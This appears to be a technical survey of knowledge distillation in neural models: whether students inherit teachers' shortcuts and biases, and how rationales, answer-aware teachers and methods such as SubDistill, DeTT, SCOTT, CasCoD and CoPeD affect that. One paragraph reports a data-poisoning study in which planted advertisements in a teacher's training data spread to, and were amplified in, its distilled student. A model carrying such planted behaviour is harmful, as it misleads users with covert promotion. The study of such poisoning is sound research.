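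A student is also smaller than its teacher, and small models may be more prone to shortcuts anyway. Students differed from models of the same size trained without a teacher by an average of only 1.4 points on ordinary items and 0.7 on out-of-distribution items. So most of the gap between student and teacher on out-of-distribution items seems to come from the student's size, not from distillation. But there were exceptions. On the image tasks, tiny models scored 7.5 points higher on out-of-distribution items without a teacher than with a teacher of the second-largest size.

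A better teacher did not reliably produce a more robust student. With ordinary training, the tiny student's spurious gap rose from 6.5 to 8.1 points when the next size up replaced its medium-sized teacher. The tiny student also agreed less often with larger teachers. Robustness transferred best between models of similar size.

Some students also correctly answered out-of-distribution items that their teachers got wrong. Cheng and colleagues suggest that these students picked up additional patterns during distillation, and that it may be possible to train students that are more robust than their teachers. But these cases do not show that a student has lost its teacher's bias, because any two imperfect models will disagree on some items and each will be right on some of those. They are evidence that distillation does not copy the teacher exactly.

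### Why a student might do worse

Cheng and colleagues' first explanation is that a small student lacks the capacity to learn everything a much larger teacher does. Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) suggest a similar explanation for language models in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*. Distillation data contain few examples of rare behaviours, and a student with limited capacity may favour the common patterns. It can then match its teacher on the task and still be less truthful. They do not test this explanation.

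The second explanation is overconfidence. Teachers gave more moderate probabilities on out-of-distribution items, but their students did not learn to do this. Models trained with a teacher also tended to be more confident than models trained without one. But accuracy depends only on which label gets the highest probability, so confidence alone cannot lower it. Overconfidence may be a sign that the student relies heavily on a cue, but that would not explain why it learned the cue.

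In *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?* (2023), Wu, Lubana and colleagues propose that a student learns the simplest rule that reproduces the teacher's outputs on the distillation data. They define a model's mechanism as the set of features its answer depends on, and they identify those features by changing one feature of an input at a time and checking whether the answer changes.

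In the image experiment, every example joined a photograph to a picture of clothing and replaced a small box in the photograph with random pixels. Depending on the dataset, the photograph, the clothing, the position of the box, or any combination of these could predict the label. This gave seven datasets and 49 pairings of a teacher's dataset with a student's. Teacher and student were both ResNet-18 models, so the student having less capacity could not explain any difference between them.

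When the box predicted the label in both datasets, the student learned to use the box almost perfectly and neglected the photograph. The teacher had done the same, so this pairing cannot show whether the student copied the rule or learned it independently. Other pairings can distinguish these explanations. A student could learn to use the clothing even though its teacher did not, as long as clothing and box went together in the distillation data. The teacher used the box to label those images correctly, and the student learned to predict the same labels from the clothing, so strictly speaking it did not inherit this rule.

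A second experiment used strings of zeros and ones. The teacher had learned a hard rule, in which some digits determine which other digits to look at, and the label depends on whether the number of ones among those is odd or even. The distillation data also contained a few extra digits that gave away the label more simply in a fixed share of the examples. Students learned the hard rule at every share below 100%, but needed more training steps as the share grew. At 100% they never learned it. So a few examples in which the extra digits don't give away the label can be enough for a student to learn the hard rule, though it may not if training stops early. Wu and colleagues caution that their results may not hold for other kinds of data.

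### How much the method matters

The hardest case is a cue that always predicts the label in training, and the choice of distillation method makes a large difference there. In *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation*, Chormai, Müller and Montavon (2026) distilled large image classifiers into small ones that only had to distinguish five kinds of wading bird. They pasted a handwritten digit into a corner of each training image to match the bird, such as a 0 for every spoonbill and a 1 for every flamingo. In the test images the digits were random. The teachers ignored the digits and stayed at least 97% accurate, so if a student relied on the digits, it had not inherited that from its teacher.

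When every training image had a digit, a small ResNet trained to match only its teacher's outputs got 45.6% of the test images right, compared with 90.8% when it trained on clean images. Guessing would give 20%. Three methods that also match the teacher's internal layers reached between 52.0% and 61.6%. A fourth, SubDistill, identifies which part of each layer's activity matters for the five birds and matches only that part, and it reached 86.4%. When half of the training images had a digit, the gap was much smaller, with 83.9% for matching outputs alone and 91.7% for SubDistill.

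SubDistill was less successful with other models. When the teacher was a vision transformer, SubDistill's student fell to 58.3% under full contamination, although the student that matched outputs alone fell to 24.0%. All the methods also had help rarely available in practice, because Chormai and colleagues chose the strength of the layer matching using validation images with random digits, which requires already knowing the shortcut.

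Lee and Lee (2023) had already reported the same problem for text in *Debiased Distillation by Transplanting the Last Layer*. They trained teachers to do well on the worst group, using extra information about which training examples followed the shortcut. They then distilled these teachers into smaller students on the ordinary, biased data. The table shows accuracy on the worst group, in percent. In CivilComments, the task is to recognize toxic online comments, and mentions of a demographic group are the shortcut.

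| Dataset | Teacher | Student, labels only | Student, labels and teacher's probabilities | Student, teacher's probabilities only | Student, DeTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 90.8 | 33.8 | 67.9 | 84.9 | 87.5 |
| CelebA | 90.7 | 44.1 | 62.0 | 84.4 | 89.5 |
| CivilComments | 78.9 | 57.5 | 69.1 | 74.0 | 75.0 |
| MultiNLI | 78.8 | 14.1 | 46.2 | 51.0 | 70.2 |

On MultiNLI, where negation words are the shortcut, the student trained on labels and probabilities scored more than 30 points below its teacher. It still scored 32 points above a student trained on the labels alone, so it inherited a good part of the teacher's robustness, although Lee and Lee present the result as a failure of distillation. The MultiNLI students in the first three columns were also weak overall, with average accuracies between 50 and 58%, so the shortcut may not account for all of their losses.

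These results seem to contradict Cheng and colleagues, who found that a teacher made almost no difference on out-of-distribution items. But Cheng and colleagues gave the model without a teacher the same protection against shortcuts as the distilled one, while Lee and Lee's student trained on labels alone had no protection, so it had more to gain from a robust teacher.

On all four datasets, students did better with the teacher's probabilities alone than with the labels mixed in. One plausible reason is that training on labels pushes the student toward full confidence on every example, which is easiest to reach by using the background. A teacher that relies on the bird gives a more moderate probability when the bird is hard to make out.

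DeTT, the method in the last column, copies the teacher's final layer into the student and trains the rest of the student to reproduce the teacher's input to that layer. It gives more weight to examples that an ordinarily trained model gets wrong, because the shortcut often fails on these. Lee and Lee also used DeTT to train a student on unrelated photographs from ImageNet, a large general collection, instead of the images in which background and bird went together. This student still got 82.1% on the worst group of Waterbirds.

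Cheng and colleagues tried three remedies, and changing the data again worked best. Training the teacher and student on data with fewer artifacts reduced the difference in spurious gap from 12.7 to 8.2 points. Distilling through a chain of progressively smaller models reduced it to 9.9, and starting the student from its teacher's weights reduced it to 11.5.

### What carries over to rationales

Some of these findings depend on the students having learned to classify by matching their teachers' probabilities. A student that trains on text does not see how confident its teacher was, so it may not become overconfident in the same way. SubDistill and DeTT need access to the teacher's internal layers, which a company that sells only a model's text does not provide. The percentages come from small classifiers and from cues that researchers often made unusually strong, so they do not predict how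 much a current language model would follow a cue in its training questions.

The basic problem does carry over to text. When a cue and the correct rule agree on every training example, neither correct text nor correct probabilities can determine which one the student learns. Filtering for correctness may even make the problem worse, because every answer the filter keeps matches the human label. For the answer tokens, training then resembles the setup in the labels-only column of Lee and Lee's results, where students did worst.

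A rationale contains information that none of these classifiers received. If the teacher's steps discuss the shape of a bird's bill and never the background, they could direct the student to the bill. This helps only if the student uses its own rationale when it answers.

### Students of a teacher's labels and text

Many researchers use a simpler method and train the student only on the teacher's labels, without probabilities or rationales. Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, used the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 to label the training texts for four tasks. They then compared RoBERTa trained on these labels with RoBERTa trained on human labels.

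On film reviews, the source of the labels made almost no difference. On a set of political manifestos with some rare categories, accuracy fell from 83.6% with human labels to 71.5% with the larger Qwen's. The macro-F1 score, which counts every category equally, fell further, from 79.4 to 60.6. Lu and Smith checked the errors by hand and found that Qwen and the student trained on its labels both did badly on the rare categories. The student trained on human labels did much better overall, so the other student's weakness came largely from copying errors in its teacher's labels.

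Their analysis explains why more data from the same teacher would not help. They split the student's expected error into two parts:

$$\text{error} \approx \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P_S) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_S \,\|\, \hat P)\big]$$

$P$ is the true label probabilities, $P_S$ the teacher's and $\hat P$ the student's, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. More examples bring the student closer to the teacher, which reduces the second term but leaves the first unchanged. In the experiments, students trained on Qwen's labels did stop improving earlier than students trained on human labels.

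The most successful remedy was to label each text several times, with different worked examples in the prompt, and to use a human label wherever the answers disagreed. This brought the score on the manifestos back to 78.0, but it requires extra queries and some human labels. Replacing only the labels Qwen was least certain about helped little. A correctness filter would remove the wrong labels, but it would also remove more examples from the rare categories, where the teacher makes the most mistakes.

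A student can also show a bias more strongly than its teacher. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) describes a teacher whose training data contained planted examples advertising an organization named "Gibble". A student distilled from this teacher put the advertisements into 73.6% of its answers on the tasks used for distillation, more than the teacher did. On 50 tasks that neither model had trained on, the student advertised six times as often as the teacher. Without the planted examples, neither model advertised at all, so the student inherited the behaviour in the strict sense. Unlike a shortcut, an advertisement does not help to predict an answer. The advertisements were also visible to anyone who read the training text, and a cue that never appears in the teacher's text might not spread in the same way.

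### A model trained on its own biased text

Researchers have also studied models that learn from their own text. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) mainly used Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They replaced 5, 10, 20 or 50% of a set of human-written training examples with text from the model and compared the results with those from training on the human-written examples alone. They tested for gender and cultural bias on ten tasks, including guessing a profession from a biography, recommending salaries, choosing whom to hire and detecting insults.

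The researchers varied the prompt in three ways to get biased text. They described one person or had the model choose between two. They mentioned one trait, such as gender, or several, and either stated the traits or only hinted at them with a name. Names usually suggest gender and culture together, so this gives six types of bias instead of eight. In one prompt, they named two nurses in the same hospital and requested a biography of "the outstanding one". For gender, they also used a neutral prompt that requested a biography without mentioning any trait.

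On the profession task, the added text raised accuracy for men's biographies and lowered it for women's, whatever the type of bias. This narrowed the gap between the two groups, because the model was more accurate on women's biographies throughout, at roughly 85 to 87% compared with 80 to 82% for men's. Li and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as a widening gap between a majority and a minority. The salary results support their conclusion better, since recommended salaries rose for both groups but more for men, who already had the higher ones. In a separate experiment with five rounds of writing and retraining, recommended salaries kept rising for men and fell for women, and accuracy on the profession task declined for both.

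In the hiring task, the model chose among eight names from four cultures. After training on its own text, it chose Spanish names more often and Arabic names less often. The disparities were largest with the neutral prompt, so the model could write text with this effect without a biased prompt. The cultural results were more mixed. Performance fell on tasks such as detecting misogyny, even with small shares of biased text, but usually improved on less closely related tasks, such as detecting spam, at shares of 10 and 20%.

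The direction of the effect depended on the model. Four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 shifted further in favour of men, as Llama had on salaries, and the larger ones shifted at least as much as the smaller ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which already chose women for most jobs, chose them more often after training on 89,600 biographies, half of them biased. It also recommended higher salaries for women and lower ones for men. A 7-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1 also shifted towards women. The text may therefore have amplified whatever leaning each model already had.

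The experiment cannot confirm this because each model trained on its own text, so the model and the text always changed together. Training Llama on GPT-4o-mini's biographies would show whether the leaning came from the text, but Li and colleagues left training on other models' text for later work. The total number of examples was fixed, so adding model-written text meant removing human-written text. A drop in accuracy could come from that loss as well as from bias.

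They tried three remedies. One put a warning that the text might contain bias in front of each generated example. Another replaced names, cultural labels and gendered words with placeholders or neutral terms. The third added a term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \big(\mathbb{E}_{P_o}[\phi(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{P_a}[\phi(x,y)]\big)^2$$

$\phi(x,y)$ is the list of numbers the model uses internally to represent an example, and the two averages are over the human-written examples ($P_o$) and the generated ones ($P_a$). The term penalizes the model for representing the two kinds of text differently on average. The warning worked best on the profession task, and the loss term worked best on hiring and salaries. Removing words reduced gender bias less, probably because the bias was not confined to those words, and no remedy worked consistently for cultural bias.

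A student can also become more biased where its teacher expressed no bias. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) compares answers item by item on questions that offer a stereotype, its opposite and the option of not choosing. In one experiment, a small model, OLMo-2-1B, was trained on the responses of Google's Gemma-2-9B. In 17,522 cases the student chose a stereotype that the baseline model had not chosen. The teacher had chosen the same stereotype in only 4.9% of these cases and had declined to answer in 94.6%. The second figure is high partly because this teacher declines so often, which left many such questions on which a new stereotype could appear. But direct copying of the teacher's answers can explain at most a twentieth of the new stereotypes, and most of the others reflect the student's failure to decline where its teacher did.

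Distillation from teachers that write out their reasoning can have a similar effect. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), models distilled from such a teacher gave stereotyped responses to 10.5% of ordinary prompts, compared with 4.9% for models with standard instruction training. Toxic responses rose much less, from 17.7% to 20.3%. The paper suggests that the students inherited or amplified their teacher's associations. A comparison with models that had no reasoning teacher can't establish this, because training on long rationales might weaken a model's restraint regardless of the teacher's biases.

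## Students that go from question to answer and ignore the rationale

A student can write a sound rationale and then ignore it when it answers. In an example from *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (Xie, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a test question described a fuchsia dog leash and a teal necklace on a desk and asked whether the leash was turquoise. The student, trained on rationales followed by answers, wrote that the leash was fuchsia and then answered "yes".

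### Why the loss allows it

When the rationale $r$ comes before the answer $a$, the loss for one example has two parts:

$$-\log P(r, a \mid q) = -\log P(r \mid q) - \log P(a \mid q, r)$$

The student can lower the last term without using the rationale $r$. *Improve Student's Reasoning Generalizability through Cascading Decomposed CoTs Distillation* (Dai, Li et al., 2024) illustrates this with a question about why someone took a swimsuit to a ski resort. The correct option is "To swim in a heated pool", which a student could find by matching "swim" to "swimsuit". If matching words gives that option a probability of 0.95, the answer adds only about 0.05 to the loss, and learning to follow the rationale as well could reduce the loss by no more than that.

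But most rationales nearly state the answer, so copying it from the rationale should be at least as easy as matching words. Students learn to rely on the question mainly when the rationales are a poor guide to the answer, and many are. Wang and colleagues read 100 rationales by OpenAI's GPT-3 and found that 42% added no information to the question and 37% did not justify the answer.

Dai and colleagues suggest that a student may also take the shortcut as it reads the question, settling on a "preset answer" and then writing a rationale to fit. The rationale and the answer would then agree even though the rationale didn't affect the answer, so looking for contradictions catches only some cases. A better test is to change the rationale, or the cue in the question, and see whether the answer changes.

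### Rationales for wrong answers

Wang and colleagues' remedy, SCOTT, changes both the teacher's text and the student's training. The teacher, a model with 20 billion parameters called GPT-NeoX, sees the correct answer $a^*$ and writes a rationale for it. Normally it would choose the most probable token at each step. SCOTT uses contrastive decoding, which also asks how much the correct answer raised each token's probability:

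$$G(t_i \mid a^*) = \log \frac{P(t_i \mid p, q, a^*, t_{<i})}{P(t_i \mid p, q, a', t_{<i})}$$

Here $p$ is the prompt with its worked examples, and $a'$ is either a wrong answer or an empty string. The teacher picks the token with the highest $\log P(t_i \mid p, q, a^*, t_{<i}) + G$. A token with a probability of 0.30 under both answers scores $-1.20$. A token with a probability of 0.20 under the correct answer and 0.05 under the wrong one scores $-0.22$, so the teacher picks it even though it is less probable.

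One question was whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries. With ordinary decoding, the teacher wrote that the back is a body part and not a fruit, while with contrastive decoding it wrote that the spine supports the body. In a human evaluation of 100 rationales, the share that justified the answer rose from 48% with ordinary decoding to 63% with contrastive decoding. However, contrastive decoding also favours words that give the answer away, because their probability rises most when the teacher is given the answer.

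For the student, Wang and colleagues added counterfactual examples. The teacher writes a rationale $r'$ for a wrong answer $a'$, and the student has to give the wrong answer after reading it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{counterfactual}} = -\sum_{t_i \in a'} \log P(t_i \mid q, r', t_{<i})$$

The training data now pairs the same question with two different answers, so the question alone no longer predicts which one to give. But a keyword marks each example as factual or counterfactual, and the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question is always the opposite of the right one. On yes-or-no questions, a student could therefore ignore every rationale, give its usual answer after one keyword and reverse it after the other. This shortcut doesn't work on multiple-choice questions because the researchers picked the wrong option at random.

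They tested the method on four sets of questions, with a 3-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 as the student. To check whether the student used its rationales, they replaced half of each rationale's tokens at random and measured how much accuracy fell. Accuracy fell more for students trained on contrastive rationales than for those trained on ordinary ones, and counterfactual training made the drop larger still. Accuracy with intact rationales stayed about the same. Larger students were more accurate, but their rationales predicted their answers less well.

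SCOTT makes students depend more on the rationales they write. The study had no out-of-distribution test, so it cannot show whether these students would do better when the cues in the questions no longer predict the answer.

### Separate steps for the rationale and the answer

Dai and colleagues split the training in two. In one task, the student sees the question and writes only the rationale. In the other, it sees the question and the teacher's rationale and gives only the answer. The loss of this method, CasCoD, is

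$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\big[-\log P(r \mid q)\big] + \alpha\big[-\log P(a \mid q, r)\big]$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the answer and worked best at about 0.3. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the rationales, and the student was Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The training questions came from 27 difficult tasks in a collection called BIG-Bench Hard, with a fifth of the questions held back for the in-domain test. The out-of-domain tests were 61 other tasks from the same family, a set of exam questions in subjects such as law and mathematics, and two sets of school science questions, one easy and one hard. The last column averages the four, in percent:

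| Training | In-domain | Out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 51.5 | 47.4 |
| Rationale, then answer | 54.2 | 38.8 |
| Rationale and answer as unconnected tasks (Hsieh and colleagues) | 42.4 | 43.4 |
| SCOTT | 42.4 | 27.9 |
| CasCoD | 59.4 | 47.2 |

SCOTT's low scores may somewhat understate how well the method works. Dai and colleagues describe their version as adding counterfactual data and do not mention SCOTT's contrastive decoding, which needs the teacher's token probabilities.

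The first row is hard to reconcile with the CasCoD paper's explanation that spurious correlations between questions and answers caused the standard student's poor out-of-domain results. The student in that row trained on the same questions, with the same correlations but no rationales. If the correlations were the main problem, it should have done worst, but it did as well as CasCoD. Perhaps a 7-billion-parameter student writes bad rationales for unfamiliar tasks, which lead to bad answers. The out-of-domain tests can't settle this because they contain new kinds of questions, not familiar questions with a known cue removed.

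It is also unclear why CasCoD works. At $\alpha = 0.5$, its loss is half the standard loss, apart from a few marker words, and the student predicts the rationale before the answer in standard training too. Dai and colleagues acknowledge the close resemblance. Yet a version that computed both parts in a single pass did worse on every dataset. The weighting does not seem to explain the gain either, since CasCoD beat standard training out of domain even at $\alpha = 0.9$. The gain holds across students. Llama 3 and Mistral 7B improved by 11 to 12 points out of domain and did slightly worse in-domain, but there was no answers-only comparison for these students.

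Dai and colleagues came closest to measuring shortcut use. They made each student answer immediately, then compared this preset answer with the answer it gave after a rationale. On the 61 other BIG-Bench tasks, the standard student was right after a rationale 47.5% of the time when its preset answer was right and 20.3% of the time when its preset answer was wrong. For CasCoD, the figures were 57.4% and 26.7%. Dai and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that preset answers did less harm.

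A more accurate student would improve on both figures, though. The difference between them is a better measure of how closely the final answer follows the preset one, and it grew from 27.2 to 30.7 points. It grew on all four out-of-domain tests, and on the hard science questions it rose from 20.5 to 34.8. Some difference is unavoidable, because a student can answer easy questions with or without a rationale. Still, these results don't suggest that CasCoD weakened the link between the question and the answer.

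### Learning from faulty rationales

Xie and colleagues used the same training questions and teacher for their method, CoPeD, but paired the correct rationale $r^+$ for each question with a faulty one, $r^-$. In one task, the student sees the question and writes $r^+$, the words "the rationale is right" and the answer. In the other, it sees the question, $r^-$ and the words "the rationale is wrong", and writes $r^+$. The student never practises giving an answer after a faulty rationale.

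CoPeD also gives each example in the answer task a weight:

$$s_i = R_i + A_i + |R_i - A_i|, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{-s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-s_j/\tau}}$$

$R_i$ and $A_i$ are the example's losses on the rationale and the answer, and $\tau$ controls how unequal the weights are. Xie and colleagues intend the absolute difference to measure how well the rationale supports the answer. But $s_i$ is always twice the larger of the two losses. For example, losses of 0.5 and 0.1 give 1.0, and so do losses of 0.5 and 0.4. An example therefore gets a high weight when both its rationale and its answer are easy to predict. The answer may be easy to predict from the question alone, so the weights could favour the examples on which the shortcut works.

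The table gives accuracy in percent for two students, with the same in-domain and out-of-domain tests as before:

| Training | Llama 2, in-domain | Llama 2, out-of-domain | Mistral, in-domain | Mistral, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale, then answer | 58.5 | 40.7 | 72.5 | 48.9 |
| CasCoD | 60.2 | 47.3 | 70.5 | 59.4 |
| CoPeD without weights | 63.1 | 49.1 | 74.4 | 56.2 |
| CoPeD | 69.8 | 48.7 | 75.2 | 57.7 |

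CoPeD's advantage over CasCoD is mostly in-domain, where a shortcut would do no harm. Out of domain, it is 1.4 points ahead with Llama 2 and 1.7 points behind with Mistral. Adding the weights to Llama 2's training raised in-domain accuracy by 6.7 points but did not improve the out-of-domain average, as one would expect if the weights favoured shortcuts. With Mistral, they raised both slightly, so the evidence is mixed.

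Xie and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judge whether each of Llama 2's in-domain answers followed from its rationale. They judged that 74.2% of answers did with standard training, 77.4% with CasCoD and 81.2% with CoPeD. This measures consistency and not shortcut use, because the finished text doesn't show whether the rationale produced the answer or the student wrote the rationale to fit it.

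The student also learned little about recognizing faulty reasoning. Having it check its own rationales made no significant difference to accuracy. When the researchers told it which rationales were wrong, it corrected 15 to 30% of its wrong answers, but on a yes-or-no question, being told that the rationale is wrong reveals the answer.

### Rationales after the answer

If students often ignore their rationales, it is odd that training on them helps at all. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, looked for the reason by moving the rationales and then damaging them. They trained three small students, GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma 2B, on three sets of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and simple science. Mistral 7B wrote the rationales. The table averages the nine combinations of student and question set:

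| Training text | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 64.9 |
| Rationale, then answer | 69.9 |
| Answer, then rationale | 73.2 |
| Shuffled rationale, then answer | 32.7 |
| Answer, then shuffled rationale | 72.0 |
| Answer, then 15 key tokens from the rationale | 74.2 |
| Answer, then the same 15 tokens shuffled | 73.8 |
| Answer, then 15 words similar to the answer | 64.8 |

Students did better in all nine combinations when the rationale came after the answer rather than before it. These students answer before writing any reasoning and can stop there, so the 8-point gain must come from training. The rationale's coherence hardly matters when it follows the answer, but students that had to write a shuffled rationale first did about as well as random guessing.

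The choice of words does matter, since words that merely resemble the answer produced no gain. Wadhwa and colleagues found the key tokens in a rationale by estimating how much each one affected the answer of a student that writes its rationale first. For a question asking whether a nerd or a bodybuilder can probably pitch a baseball faster, the key tokens include "strength", "throw" and "faster". *Capture the Key in Reasoning to Enhance CoT Distillation Generalization* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2025) similarly estimates that only about 4.7% of the steps in rationales affect the conclusion.

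The rationale seems to work here as a richer label that shows the student which ideas connect the question to the answer. Training then improves the direct route from question to answer. This route isn't necessarily a shortcut, since strength is a good reason to expect a faster pitch. The study has no out-of-distribution test, so it doesn't show which students learned about strength and which learned something incidental.

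The comparison between the two positions is flawed because neither version tested a student that reasons before it decides. Mistral saw the correct answer before it wrote each rationale, and the worked examples in its prompt all began with "The answer is [letter] because". A student trained to write such a rationale first therefore had to commit to an answer within its first few words.

Adding a rationale after the answer does not always beat training on answers alone, though. In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's Qwen1.5 models on Chinese tasks such as topic classification and reading comprehension. The smallest model, with 500 million parameters, averaged 73.4% when trained on answers alone, 68.1% with the rationale after the answer and 61.3% with the rationale first.

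Shi and colleagues blame the usual practice of averaging the loss over all tokens. If a label has 2 tokens and its rationale has 98, the label gets only 2% of the weight in that average. When they trained the label and rationale as separate tasks, averaged the loss over each one's tokens and added the two averages, the same student reached 77.0%.

### When following the rationale does harm

Other students do appear to follow their rationales, which can make them less accurate. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2 on GPT-3.5's rationales for 18 tasks. GPT-3.5 generated the answers itself, and the researchers kept only the rationales that led to correct answers. Compared with training on answers alone, training with rationales raised accuracy by more than 40 points on four sets of mathematics problems but lowered it on 11 of the 18 tasks, including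 many simple classification tasks. The drop disappeared when the researchers replaced each rationale with a blank sequence of the same length, so the rationales' content caused it.

Zhu and colleagues then read 100 cases in which the student with rationales was wrong and the student without them was right. In 75, the reasoning was illogical or off-topic and led to the wrong answer. In one of these, the student discussed Sun Microsystems' business decisions and classified a technology story as business. In another 23, the rationale just restated the problem. In only 2 did the answer contradict the rationale, as in the dog leash example. A student that settled on its answer before writing the rationale would also seldom contradict itself, so the rarity of contradictions does not prove that the rationales caused the errors. But the student without rationales got all 100 right, so many of the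 rationales probably did cause errors.

In the largest experiment on this problem, *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the health records of 42,566 people in UK Biobank, a large British database, to predict who would develop Alzheimer's disease or a related dementia within five years. Of these people, 8,802 developed dementia. On average, a record contained about 18 of the 1,167 possible diagnoses and other features. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 received each training record with its outcome and explained why that outcome was plausible.

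The students were two Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Each was trained separately on the outcome alone, on a free-form rationale followed by the outcome, and on a rationale in three fixed steps followed by the outcome. With three training-set sizes, four learning rates and seven ways of sampling the output, there were 504 configurations. These came from only 72 training runs, because each trained model was sampled in all seven ways, so the 504 results are not fully independent.

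Su and colleagues scored the models by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person who later develops dementia gets a higher risk score than one who does not. Guessing gives 0.5. Students trained on outcomes alone averaged 0.734, compared with 0.604 for those trained with free-form rationales and 0.592 for those trained with the three steps, so fixing the form of the rationale did not help. The best student trained with rationales scored 0.698, compared with 0.849 for the best trained without them. Ten times as much training data raised the outcome-only average by 0.065 and the free-form average by 0.030, but made no significant difference with the three steps.

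Poor medical content does not seem to be the cause. A clinical expert rated a sample of the rationales highly for accuracy and for keeping to the record. Su and colleagues also put five worked examples with rationales into the prompts of untrained models, which raised the models' average score from 0.563 to 0.648. They take this as further evidence that the rationales are useful. But they did not try the same examples without rationales, so the gain could come from the records and outcomes in the examples.

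Moving the same free-form rationales from before the outcome to after it raised ROC-AUC from 0.738 to 0.814 for one model and from 0.676 to 0.788 for the other, slightly above the matching students trained on outcomes alone. The original drop can't be due to long rationales diluting the loss on the label, because both orders used the same text.

Su and colleagues offer a more convincing explanation. A health record does not determine whether someone will develop dementia, but GPT-5.4 was given the outcome and wrote a rationale supporting it. The rationale therefore leaks the label, and during training the student can infer the outcome from it. At test time the student has to write its own rationale without knowing the outcome, and its prediction depends on which outcome that rationale happens to favor.

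The errors fit this account. Among 853 test records, the best student with free-form rationales raised 86 false alarms and missed 112 cases, while the best student without rationales raised 26 and missed 98. The student with rationales also gave more weight to signs of generally poor health, such as corneal disorders and duodenal ulcers. A check on cardiovascular disease gave a similar result, with 0.632 for rationale first and 0.669 for the outcome alone, but each figure came from a single training run. The test of order covered only dementia.

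### Whose shortcut is it?

In most of these studies, as in the earlier example of the word "only", students can learn the link from question to answer without a teacher. The students in Dai and colleagues' answers-only comparison saw none of the teacher's reasoning.

A teacher can still affect how much the student uses the rationales. Wang and colleagues say that students inherit the inconsistency between the teacher's rationales and its answers, and their comparison of decoding methods supports this. With the same teacher model and questions, the student used its rationales more when the teacher's rationales supported the answers better. Human-written rationales can lead to the same problem. Scrambling half of the rationale lowered the accuracy of a student trained on them by as little as 1.1 points on one set of questions, so that student barely used its rationales. Its accuracy was still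 slightly higher than that of the other students, and Wang and colleagues suspect that it exploited correlations in the questions. The student inherits a weak connection between rationale and answer, which allows it to find a shortcut on its own.

The dementia students had a different problem, which arose because the prompt told GPT-5.4 to argue for a known outcome. To confirm this, one could have GPT-5.4 write rationales without seeing the outcome and keep only those that predict it correctly, although this would remove many of the hardest cases.

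None of these studies measured whether the teacher relied on a cue in the questions, so none can show that a student inherited such a shortcut. A proper test would again compare a biased teacher with a control teacher, using only questions that both answer correctly. The biased teacher would be one that relies on a cue such as matching words. Both teachers would write rationales for two sets of questions, one in which the cue predicts the answer and one in which it does not. If a student follows the cue after training on the first set, regardless of which teacher it had, it probably learned the shortcut from the questions. If a student follows the cue after training on the second set, but only when its teacher relies on the cue, it learned the shortcut from the rationales.

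## Rationales written by a teacher that was shown the answer

Filtering out rationales with wrong answers leaves no training data for the problems a teacher cannot solve, and a student could often learn most from those problems. Showing the teacher the answer first keeps them in the training data, because nearly every rationale then passes the filter.

### Why researchers show the teacher the answer

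In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on its own rationales. The model answered every training question with a rationale, and the researchers fine-tuned the original model on the rationales that ended in the right answer. The improved model then wrote the next round. This loop stalled once the model stopped solving new problems, so the researchers marked the correct option in the prompt for each question it got wrong and asked again. One question was where you put your grapes just before checking out, with "grocery cart" marked as correct. The researchers removed the mark before training, so the training data looked as if the model had found the answer unaided.

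Zelikman and colleagues called this step rationalization. It raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and from 10.1% to 10.7% on grade-school mathematics. The mathematics result is weak evidence either way, because only 0.5% of the training problems had rationalized solutions and the version with rationalization also trained for ten more rounds. They left open when and why the step helps.

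Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RAVR*, offer a mathematical argument for it. Let $s(z)$ be the probability that a model gives the correct answer $y^*$ to question $x$ after writing the rationale $z$, and let $\mu$ be the average of $s(z)$ over the rationales it writes from the question alone. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a rationale given the answer as well is

$$\pi(z \mid x, y^*) = \frac{s(z)}{\mu}\,\pi(z \mid x)$$

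A rationale $z$ leads to the right answer with probability $s(z)$. When the teacher is shown the answer, rationales with an above-average $s(z)$ become more common, and the average rises from $\mu$ to $\mu + \operatorname{Var}(s)/\mu$. For example, if half of a teacher's rationales lead to the right answer with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.1, then $\mu$ is 0.5, the variance is 0.16, and knowing the answer raises the average to 0.82.

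However, $s(z)$ measures only how probable a rationale makes the answer. A rationale that just states the answer has an $s(z)$ close to 1, so showing the teacher the answer makes this kind more common too. Lin and colleagues guard against this by prompting the model to write as if it were discovering the solution, and by penalizing differences from the rationales it writes without the answer. *Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?* (2025) describes a cruder safeguard, a scan for rationales that mention the "original answer". The scan can miss rationales that were written to reach the given answer but don't mention that it was given.

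### The same problems with and without the answer

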